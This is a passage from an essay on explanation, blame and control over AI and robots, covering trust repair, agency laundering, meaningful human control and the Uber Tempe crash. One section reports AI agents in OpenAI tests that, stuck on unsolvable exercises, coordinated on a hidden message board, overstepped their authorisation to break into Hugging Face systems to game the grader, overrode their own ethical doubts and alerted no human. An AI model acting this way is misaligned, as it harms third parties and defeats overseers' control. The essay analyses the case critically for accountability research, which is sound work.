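Explanation is one of several ways to win back trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found mixed results. It also describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot made repeated mistakes and no strategy fully restored trust, though the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after both moral and practical failures, and compensation worked best. This is a reason not to expect too much from words. Compensation requires somebody to give something up, so it is closer to the consequences that Bovens includes in accountability.

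*When Robots Say No* cites a navigation study in which Bai and Chen found that a robot regained the most trust when it attributed its failure to external factors, and the least when it attributed it to a lack of integrity. This should worry anyone who judges explanations by how much trust they restore, because a maker who chose explanations that way would end up with robots that attribute their failures to circumstances. If a robot had been set to save staff time at patients' expense, an inspector would need to be told so, but that explanation would probably restore the least trust.

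### How an explanation could redirect blame

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations can also misdirect blame. They argue that when a system explains its decisions afterwards, the explanations may shift blame from the developers to the system itself or to the people it makes decisions about.

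The argument about blaming the machine starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons they acted on, when those reasons fall short of what your relationship requires. A system that offers reasons therefore looks like something one could blame. Lima and colleagues add two points from psychology. People regard an action as more intentional if they think it came from beliefs and desires, and they blame intentional harm more. They also blame an agent more if they think it could have prevented the harm, and a system that explains itself seems capable. For example, the explanation "I judged that your mother understood the risk" suggests that the system could have judged otherwise.

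The argument about the people affected is that explanations can make them seem to have control over a decision. Suppose April's rejection comes with the message, "With two more years of experience, you would have made the shortlist." Some researchers recommend counterfactual explanations like this one because they help people contest a decision or get a better result next time. But if April seems to understand the system and to have a way to change its decision, other people may conclude that the decision is partly up to her. Lima and colleagues think this control is mostly an illusion, because April did not choose the criterion and may be unable to meet it. They give the example of a loan applicant who is told that she has too little collateral, which gives her nothing useful to act on.

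Developers could exploit both mistakes. Lima and colleagues borrow the term *agency laundering* from Rubel and his co-authors, who use it for people who distance themselves from a morally suspect action by letting an algorithm take responsibility for it. An explanation makes this easier. Imagine two letters to the daughter:

- "The system assessed your mother as competent and decided to respect her wishes."
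- "We set the system to accept a refusal when it rates a patient as competent, and we chose how it makes that rating."

Both letters could be true, but the first presents the robot as the one who decided, while the second tells the daughter whom to question. The home and the maker can choose which one she receives, because they control what the explanation contains.

Lima and colleagues also worry that companies will offer explanations voluntarily to avoid regulation, and that explanations will leave too much of the work to victims. American employment law already requires a person who alleges unequal treatment to prove it. If April receives a tool that seems to let her prove discrimination, people may expect her to do so, even though she doesn't control or fully understand the software.

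To prevent this, they recommend that developers first ask whether an explanation is needed at all, prefer models that people can understand directly, and test explanations with the people who will receive them. They also recommend that explanations not emphasise the system's role as an agent. This takes little effort to follow, and the second letter shows roughly what it would involve.

### What the evidence supports

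Much of this argument combines findings from studies that did not vary whether the machine explained itself. The studies Lima and colleagues cite show that people blame algorithms for life-and-death choices, blame systems described as autonomous about as much as humans, and blame software that makes bail decisions about as much as human judges. Separate research on human agents links blame to reasons, intentions and capacity. The claim that explanations increase the blame a machine receives is an inference from these combined findings. The claim that April will receive more blame has less support. It rests on an analysis of control and on evidence that people misunderstand and misuse explanations.

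The first inference needs a qualification, which Lima and colleagues partly supply when they accept that good reasons reduce blame and bad reasons increase it. If so, an explanation should draw blame onto a machine when its reasons seem bad and away from it when they seem good. In experiments by Phillips and Malle, people disapproved less of robots that justified their choices, which supports the second half of this prediction. Either outcome could suit a developer, because people can blame the robot instead when its reasons seem bad, and may not look for anyone to blame when they seem good.

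People who blame a machine do not necessarily blame its developer less, since they can be angry with both at once. In the drone simulation by Tolmeijer and colleagues, participants held the programmer and the seller more responsible than the AI adviser.

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked participants about robots that deceive people in different ways. When a robot concealed what it could do, participants offered the fewest justifications and were most likely to say that someone other than the robot was involved. So people may start looking for the humans behind a robot when they cannot see its conduct as a defensible choice. If the reverse is also true, a robot with a ready justification would shield its makers. That would support Lima and colleagues' main worry through a different mechanism from the one they describe, but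 the study did not test the reverse.

A direct test of their argument has to keep the harmful decision the same, vary only the explanation, and ask participants separately how much blame the system, the developer, the buyer and the affected person deserve. The test could also show whether the first of the two letters protects the home. It would need to include people in April's position, because someone who has just lost a job opportunity may be less willing than a bystander to accept that the outcome was up to her.

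### Whom people want to punish

John Danaher argues that people who see an agent cause harm want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. If the machine cannot properly be punished and no human deserves to be, this desire has no legitimate target. Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*. Kneer and Christen warn that people might then punish a programmer who took every reasonable precaution, or blame the machine and let off a commander who was at fault. They add that manufacturers might encourage the second mistake. Danaher also argues that people may lose faith in the law if it repeatedly fails to satisfy their desire for punishment.

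Kneer and Christen based an experiment on Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers, and analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, a general sends the aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs the soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. Whether the pilot was human or AI made no significant difference to how wrong participants considered the bombing, and the difference between countries was very small.

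So people in all three countries condemned the act about equally, whoever carried it out. But the questions did not cover punishment, and condemning an act does not settle who should be punished for it. Other research on blame has produced conflicting results. Kneer and Christen cite some studies in which people judged artificial agents less harshly than humans, and others in which people blamed artificial agents as much as humans or more.

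Some of this variation comes from what the machine did. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that both Japanese and American participants blamed a robot more when it failed to intervene in a moral dilemma. The two groups differed somewhat in how far they treated robots as moral agents and in the norms they applied to them.

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) describes three earlier studies that compared robots with humans. In the first, 633 people read about a runaway train in a coal mine. It would kill four miners unless someone diverted it onto a side track, where it would kill one. Depending on the version, a repairman, a repair robot or an AI had to decide, and pictures showed the robot as either mechanical or humanlike. Across the three studies, people blamed the human more for diverting the train than for leaving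 it on course, but blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving it on course. This reversal did not appear with the humanlike robot. Earlier experiments had shown that wording that emphasised the victims could also remove the reversal.

This could matter for the care robot, because accepting the refusal looks like inaction. Under the do-no-harm principle, the robot would explain that it did not cause the missed dose. The daughter might tolerate that answer from a tired nurse but reject it from a machine meant to bring the tablet. The comparison is loose, because nobody on the ward had to sacrifice one person to save four. Appearance also affects blame, so a maker could change how much its robot receives, and for what, by giving it a different face. That is another reason to be cautious about using people's anger as a guide to who deserves it.

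### Relying on explained advice

An explanation that restores trust also affects what people do next, and trust is useful only if the system deserves it. *Overreliance* is accepting advice that one should have rejected, and is easy to confuse with accepting advice more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 100 suggestions to the nurse, each a choice between two options, and that 80 are right.

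| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| All suggestions accepted | 82 | 94 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

With explanations, the nurse accepts six more right suggestions and six more wrong ones, so she makes the same number of correct decisions as before. But her rate of overreliance rises from 50% to 80%. The manufacturer could truthfully report that explanations raised acceptance from 82% to 94%, and a hospital manager might take this for an improvement.

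Lima and colleagues cite research in which people relied too heavily on algorithmic recommendations, partly because they trusted the explanations too much. Explanations cannot be the whole cause, though, because people in the larger ChatGPT experiment accepted moral advice just as readily without an argument. Moral advice is also harder to score than the suggestions in the table, because there may be no agreed right answer. One can still check whether the nurse noticed a false statement in the reasons, such as a claim that the patient was alert when she had been confused since the afternoon.

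People in a field study of military decisions were more sceptical. *Robots in the moral loop* reports that many participants with a robot adviser doubted its moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them described following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. These accounts are only partly reassuring, because Krügel and colleagues had found that people underestimate how much a chatbot influences them, and someone who had absorbed the robot's reasoning would also present it as her own.

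People can also lose trust in a system after it fails, and attempts to restore that trust can make overreliance worse. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of research on human–AI teams, describes trust as falling quickly after a failure and recovering slowly. It recommends that systems make their reasoning and corrections visible when trust is under threat, without social cues that raise expectations too high. But sometimes trust should stay low, and *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* warns that if a robot is good at repairing trust but cannot do a task any better, people will probably trust it when they shouldn't.

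Current evidence does not justify assuming that adding explanations protects against overreliance. Their content probably matters more than their presence. If the robot says "The patient is competent to refuse," the nurse has to take its assessment on trust. If it says "She gave the right date and repeated the risk back to me," the nurse can compare that with what she saw that afternoon. The firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues offers some support, since people took decisions back more often when the explanation described what could go wrong under each option.

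### Whether a calmer listener has received an account

Suppose the daughter arrives furious, hears the robot's justification and goes home calm. Her calm could mean that somebody has accounted for the decision, or only that somebody has persuaded her.

Several findings support the first reading. In Phillips and Malle's experiments, naming the norms and values behind a choice had more effect than a plain explanation, which suggests that people respond to the kind of reason that accountability requires. Phillips and Malle think participants still blamed the robot for the particular act but thought better of its judgement in general, which is a more discriminating response than being soothed. The participants who considered a robot that hid its abilities found few justifications for it, so people do not seem to excuse everything a robot does. A daughter who calms down because her questions have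 been answered has received part of what she was owed.

But she would calm down just as much if Robot B said the same sentence. She can't see what produced the words, so her reaction doesn't show whether the justification is faithful or invented. It may depend mainly on whether the explanation is believable. People sometimes suspect hidden risks or bad intentions behind an offer that seems too generous. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (2026), Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch found that plausible explanations reduce this suspicion. They point out that robots in earlier studies had given an implausible explanation. A robot that offered people a cookie and two dollars explained that it had eaten cookies with friends. If there really is a hidden cost, such as a setting that saves the home money, a plausible explanation would remove a suspicion that the daughter was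 right to have.

The second reading seems the safer default, because a good account can also leave people less calm. It gives them grounds for a judgement, which may be severe. If Herbert's company truthfully told April that the system had marked her down for her race, she would be angrier than before, but she would have received a far better account than a polite letter about her lack of experience.

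The daughter's calm is better evidence that the explanation accounted for the decision if it lasts after she has had a chance to check what she heard. The home could let her ask the manager more questions, show her the inspectorate's findings, and ask her again a month later what she thinks. If she learns that the robot had checked only whether the nurse was busy, and her anger returns, the first conversation persuaded her without accounting for the decision. A home that only counts complaints would miss this and have reason to keep using the same explanation.

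## When a choice is explained but nobody controlled it

The daughter may eventually learn exactly why the robot accepted her mother's refusal, and also that nobody could have made it choose differently. The choice would then be explained, but nobody would have controlled it. Four versions of the night shift show that explanation and control can each exist without the other.

| | Someone could have changed the choice | Nobody could have changed it |
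|---|---|---|
| Explained | At nine the robot sends the nurse its reasons for accepting the refusal, and she decides what to do. | The robot accepts the refusal on its own. In the morning the inspectorate establishes its real reasons. |
| Not explained | The robot heads for the wrong bed with the tablet. A nurse who is walking past stops it, and nobody ever finds out why it went there. | The robot accepts the refusal on its own, then loses its records in a restart. |

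In both right-hand cases the nurse was on the other floor and knew nothing, so what the records show in the morning doesn't change what she could have done. In the bottom left case she prevents a mistake that she doesn't understand. Explanation does help in the top left case, because it reaches the nurse while the decision is still open. She would have had some control even if the robot had sent the question without its reasons, but the reasons help her use that control well.

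### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

The table uses a rough idea of control. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a more careful one, *guidance control*, which has two conditions. As Kozlovski summarises them, *reasons-responsiveness* requires that a person can recognise the relevant reasons (receptivity) and act on them (reactivity), and *ownership* requires that the process that led to her decision was really her own. Drugs, manipulation or brainwashing can undermine ownership.

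Suppose a tired nurse decides not to look in on a patient. She is receptive if she would have noticed signs that the patient was confused, and reactive if she would then have gone into the room. If both are true and nobody has drugged or manipulated her, she has guidance control over her decision, even if it is a bad one.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted these conditions to machines in their theory of meaningful human control. They turned reasons-responsiveness into *tracking*, which requires a system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They turned ownership into *tracing*, which requires at least one human who understands what the system can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

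The word "system" is broader here than usual. For a self-driving car, it covers the car, its passengers, the traffic laws and the institutions that make them. The passenger may want to be home in time for a football match, but she also wants to arrive alive, and the law forbids speeding whatever she wants. A car that tracks human reasons has to identify all of these and weigh them. (Sometimes the reasons don't settle what to do, as Kozlovski argues.)

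Tracking also changes who can count as a controller. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) explains that control in this sense depends more on whether the system's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons than on a causal link such as a hand on the wheel. Suppose the home's managers want a nurse to hear about every missed heart tablet. They have some control over the robot, even while they are asleep, if it would call her for that reason, but none if it calls her only because its battery is low, even though it does what they want.

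So the nurse's absence does not prove that nobody controlled the robot. The standard for control has two parts, tracking and tracing. Tracking alone might seem a loose use of the word "control", and Kozlovski himself says it can be understood as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Tracing adds a person who, according to Kozlovski, needs suitable training, the physical and mental ability to do the job, and a system that makes it technically possible for her to act on her responsibility.

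The move from ownership to tracing seems the larger of the two changes. The nurse owns her decision because it came from her own thinking, whereas a manager who accepts responsibility for a robot is answering for a process that was never part of her thinking. The manager may accept more responsibility than she can handle.

### What an explanation adds to each condition

Tracking requires the system to respond verifiably to the right reasons. An explanation can help only with the verification. Robot A, which checked whether the patient understood the risk, responded to that reason before it explained anything. Robot B checked only whether the nurse was busy. If engineers had made its explanations honest, the inspectorate would have discovered the failure sooner, but the robot still would not have responded to the right reasons.

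An explanation contributes more to tracing. A manager who reads the robot's reports every week for a year learns how it treats an ambiguous refusal, which is part of understanding what it can do. But she could read a hundred accurate reports and still think of them as the maker's concern, without appreciating her own responsibility. A report that named her as the person who approved the settings might remind her of it.

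These contributions have to come before the choice takes effect. A report the next morning can reveal that someone had control, for instance if the log shows that the nurse read an alert and ignored it. But she had that control before anyone wrote the report.

An explanation that comes after the robot's decision can still be early enough to change the result. If the patient could safely have taken her tablet at any time before midnight, an explanation at ten o'clock would have been in time. The deadline for explaining depends on when the harm becomes irreversible, which may be hours or days after the machine acts.

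The home might also say in the morning, "We have looked at this and we stand by it." It would then have to defend the choice to the daughter and perhaps pay for it, as a parent might pay for a window their child broke. But the home still had no control over the choice when it was made the night before.

### The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct what happened. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving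 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Predicted by turns that she was stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
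| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Began a one-second pause in which it would not brake |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had built in the one-second pause because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. If, after the pause, the system calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent a crash, it would not brake hard to make the crash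 less severe. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been looking at the car's tablet display, but its data showed no interaction at that time. Investigators found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds and, if she had been watching, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

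The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017 so that it could run more cars. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. The NTSB listed poor oversight by Arizona's transport department as a further contributing factor, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

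Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). ABC15 reported that, under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Prosecutors had announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable.

This explanation is about as good as any forum is likely to get. It is faithful because it comes from records the system made as it drove, and it shows why the car did not brake earlier. But investigators took 20 months to produce it, and it describes a crash that somebody could have prevented. For most of those 5.6 seconds, the case belongs on the left of the four-case table.

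Vasquez seems to have had guidance control. She could have recognised the reason to brake and acted on it, and nobody forced her to watch the show. It is less clear that the test programme met the tracing condition. Uber had trained her, and she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, but that experience may have made her worse at the job. The NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had assigned her to take over within a second or so, but it then removed the colleague who might have kept her alert and rarely checked whether she was watching the road.

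The tracking condition failed more clearly. A person in the road is the most important reason for a car to brake. Uber's system did respond to a human reason, the wish to avoid false alarms, but gave it priority for one of the last seconds in which braking could still have helped. People had made that choice in advance, with plenty of time to consider it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was a set of cybersecurity exercises in which each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

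OpenAI published this account on 26 August together with a technical report. On the same day, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

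The agents had clear instructions to use only the intended weakness in the exercise, and they would fail if they succeeded in any other way. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. But many exercises had no solution. OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these exercises began looking for ways to deceive the program that they thought would mark their work. Most of the agents that joined the attack seem to have hoped that Hugging Face's data would show how this program worked.

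Many agents recognised that they were going too far. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A third hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part. One group decided against emailing the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulative, while the break-in continued.

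In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the agents were often receptive to the reasons against the attack but seldom reactive to them. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did. None tried to alert a human, and only three to six appear to have considered it. One of these noted that there was no user to notify. An agent that wanted to ask whether it should abandon an impossible exercise would also have had nobody to ask.

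The attack also achieved nothing for the agents. After reading about the test online, they believed the marking program would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version did not, and many of the agents could have passed days earlier with answers they already had.

This record of reasons is unusually rich, and the agents wrote most of it as they acted rather than afterwards for investigators, but it has gaps. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July, and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but the investigators said they had noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests, and the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification.

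The investigators also had far more material than people could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators took some time to catch. They could not rule out that it had misled them. A forum that wants to question an explanation of this kind may have to rely on a machine to interpret it.

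### Whether anyone at OpenAI had control

An action that no human directed may still be one that humans could have prevented, as OpenAI's own account shows. The company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure in the same exercises, and found that adding ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

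OpenAI also had software that reads models' reasoning and raises an alarm, but had not applied it to this test. The company believes that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has been improving the software since the incident, so this estimate may be optimistic. Still, it suggests that the agents' reasons were available in time to be useful, but nobody was reading them.

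OpenAI had warnings too. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team blocked one of their routes and rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild happened to erase the board, but the leaders of the response did not know what the board was or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents had set up a new board by the end of the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's technical report as showing that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

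So the tracing condition failed. Some people at OpenAI knew part of what the agents could do, but that knowledge did not reach the people with the power to stop the tests. The incident falls between the two columns of the four-case table. Once the attack was under way, nobody at OpenAI could stop it because nobody there knew about it. The company's alarms went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

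OpenAI answered for the incident by telling Hugging Face what it had found, announcing its involvement on 21 July, and writing that it "should never have occurred". It also locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some training. It now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever they have tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken. It concluded that companies must keep their systems "under meaningful human control".

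These are real steps, and some were expensive. But OpenAI had considerable influence over the outside investigation. It set the period to be covered and agreed on the list of questions with the investigators. Official hearings would be a different kind of forum.

### Control over later acts

A defender of explanation can accept that it comes too late for the act it explains, but argue that it gives people control over the next one. The changes made after the crash in Tempe support this. Uber changed its software so that the car kept the record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object, and braked as hard as the system allowed even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in the car, and monitored operators' attention as they drove. The city removed a decorative brick path in the central reservation that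 had looked like a place to cross, and put rocks there instead. Each change corresponds to part of the explanation of the crash, and different people had the power to make different changes.

The reply works less well when the explanation doesn't identify the cause. In early July OpenAI's security team knew how the agents had gained access to one service, and it closed that route. It did not understand that the agents were cooperating, or why, and they soon found other routes. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. OpenAI has partly answered the first question. It found that complex cheating had become more common during one training run and that the training had then reinforced it, but it says only that this "may have contributed"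 to the misbehaviour.

Somebody must also act on the explanation. The NTSB found in 2019 that, more than a year after the crash, Arizona had not set up a process for approving tests of self-driving cars. The state could have used the explanation to control later tests, but it did not.

Explanations of earlier failures do give people control over later ones, but this reply is also hard to use in defence of a particular company, because both events followed earlier failures. Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones when it let Vasquez drive alone with little supervision. OpenAI had already seen its agents communicating when it restarted the tests. Both companies therefore had more control than they first appear to have had, which makes it harder to say that nobody was responsible.

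### Who is responsible

The agents identified the reasons against the attack, described it as unethical and went ahead. In a person, that would be strong evidence of guilt, so someone might want to blame the agents. But nothing anyone could do to them would hold them to account. OpenAI locked away the model's parameters for safety, and there is no sign that this penalized the model in any sense that matters. That leaves three main positions about the humans.

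Matthias and Sparrow would probably take the first position, that *nobody* is responsible, if no human could have predicted or controlled what the agents did. No individual planned the break-in. The agents combined weaknesses that nobody knew about, and persuaded one another to do things that few might have done alone. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", so there may have been no hostile aim for a person to detect. Someone who approved the restart on 7 July without having heard about the message board could fairly say she had no idea this would happen.

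That may well excuse her, but it doesn't excuse everyone, because responsibility for a risk does not require foreseeing the exact form the harm will take. The case for a gap would be stronger if there had been no warnings and OpenAI had run its monitors as usual. The crash in Tempe is an even weaker example, since a self-driving car has to be ready for a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

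On the second view, *those who deployed the system* are responsible, because they chose to release something whose behaviour they could not fully predict. This fits OpenAI well, since it chose the exercises, the number of agents, the safeguards and the absence of monitoring, and gained whatever knowledge the tests produced. Hugging Face's chief executive said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That rules out malice as a ground for blame, but not negligence, which doesn't require intent.

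The weakness of this view is that OpenAI is a company, so what its staff knew in May and what its leaders decided in July are facts about different people, and perhaps none of them was badly at fault. I think this matters for blame but much less for answerability. A company can organise how its teams pass on warnings, and OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated them contributed to the incident. It therefore owes Hugging Face an answer for the whole break-in, whichever employees deserve criticism.

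The third position gives *many people* part of the responsibility. The NTSB's findings come close to supporting it, although the agency does not assign blame. Vasquez, her supervisors, the engineers who designed the pause, the executives who removed the second operator and the state officials who let the tests go ahead all contributed to the crash. Kiener's view would make each of them answerable if they had an obligation to guard against this kind of harm. That condition matters because a victim can also contribute to the harm. Herzberg's decision to cross where she did contributed to the crash, but Uber had brought an experimental car onto a public road, and she had no obligation to answer for its failures.

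Critics of shared responsibility worry that everyone will point to someone else, so that many small shares of blame add up to less than the whole. The aftermath of the crash suggests a different danger, that one person will be blamed for what many caused. Investigators found causes in many places, but the criminal case settled on Vasquez, the person closest to the wheel. She deserved some blame, but convicting her alone fits poorly with an explanation in which the company made so many of the decisive choices.

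For the crash, the third view seems best, with a larger share of responsibility for Uber than the courts gave it. For the break-in, Hugging Face has somebody to question under the second view, and the third is a better guide to what OpenAI should then ask its own staff. The care robot's case depends on whether anyone at the home had looked at how the robot's settings were changing over those months, which the daughter's story has so far left out. If the manager had seen that it was giving up on patients sooner each week, she had control and did not use it. If nobody looked, the home must explain why not. If somebody looked carefully and saw nothing wrong, there may be no one to blame for that night, though the home still has to face the daughter and tell her so.

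## Proposals for deciding who must answer

Even if nobody deserves blame for the missed dose, somebody can have a duty to answer the daughter, pay for her mother's treatment or change the robot. A society can decide who that is before anything goes wrong. Philosophers, legislators and computer scientists have suggested four ways to do this. They differ in how much they depend on explaining the robot's choice and on anyone having controlled it.

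| Proposal | Who answers | Explanation needed | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting responsibility in advance | Whoever signed | None of the particular choice, but the signatory should understand the system | Over whether to use the system |
| Liability without fault | Usually the manufacturer | None, although a maker that cannot explain its product may lose in court | None over the particular choice |
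| Duties to explain and keep records | The organisation that made or used the decision | A true account that the affected person can understand | Over the records |
| Agents that give accounts themselves | The agent at first, then the people in charge of it | Answers to repeated questions and challenges | Someone must be able to change the agent afterwards |

### Accepting responsibility in advance

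In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens answered Sparrow's argument about the autonomous aircraft by proposing that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree beforehand to be responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon did. They called this "blank check" responsibility, because only the agreement has to connect the person to a particular killing. In return for the prestige of her office, she lets part of her future depend on a machine she cannot predict. In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot Harm* (2023), they extended the idea to all robots and to anyone who activates one.

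The manager of the nursing home could sign such an agreement before the robot's first night shift. The daughter would then know whom to see in the morning, even if nobody could explain why the robot accepted the refusal. The manager would need control only over whether the robot went on duty, not over what it did at nine o'clock.

Critics can object that this makes her a scapegoat, because signing gives her neither the knowledge nor the control that Matthias's first premise requires. Champagne and Tonkens reply that she accepts the burden voluntarily and before anyone knows the outcome, whereas other people choose a scapegoat afterwards. This seems a good reply if she is agreeing to answer for the robot, as they put it in 2023, since people can promise to give reasons, apologise and pay. But a promise can't make her guilty, so the daughter would have someone to question but perhaps nobody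 to resent.

The reply also depends on how freely and knowingly the person signs. A night nurse who would lose her job if she refused has not really volunteered. A manager who was never told that the robot adjusts its own settings has hardly agreed to answer for the results. The manager needs an explanation of how the robot works before signing, but not of each choice it makes later.

The United Kingdom has made a version of this idea law for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May 2024, each authorised self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity". This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the car keeps driving safely and legally in the places and conditions for which the government authorised it. The company must be of good repute, have enough money and be competent to do the job. The person in the driving seat, called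 the user-in-charge, generally commits no offence for how the car drives itself, but she must still insure it and take over when it properly signals her to do so.

The company's acceptance therefore covers only defined conditions. The regulator can order the company to put things right, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, can be a crime. Victims do not have to wait for any of these measures to be compensated, because a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay for accidents that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

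The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. A company's engineers may be more willing to tell such an inspector what went wrong, but the daughter in a comparable case would want a second forum that could pass judgement.

The Act would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash. It counts a car as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately, and monitoring was her job. A company could exploit this by keeping someone behind the wheel to monitor the car and take the blame. The main authorisation scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it was aiming to have the scheme in place in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how companies will behave under it.

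### Liability without fault

A legislature can also make somebody pay without their agreement. The European Union has done so for defective products since 1985, and its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly includes software and AI systems. Member states had to update their national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. A care robot already in use before then would remain under the old rules.

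An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider how the product's continued learning affects its safety. The maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect is in software it still controls. This answers part of Matthias's argument, in which the maker lost control because the machine kept learning.

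Suppose the patient sues the robot's maker under these rules. The case might go as follows:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the log entry and her hospital records.
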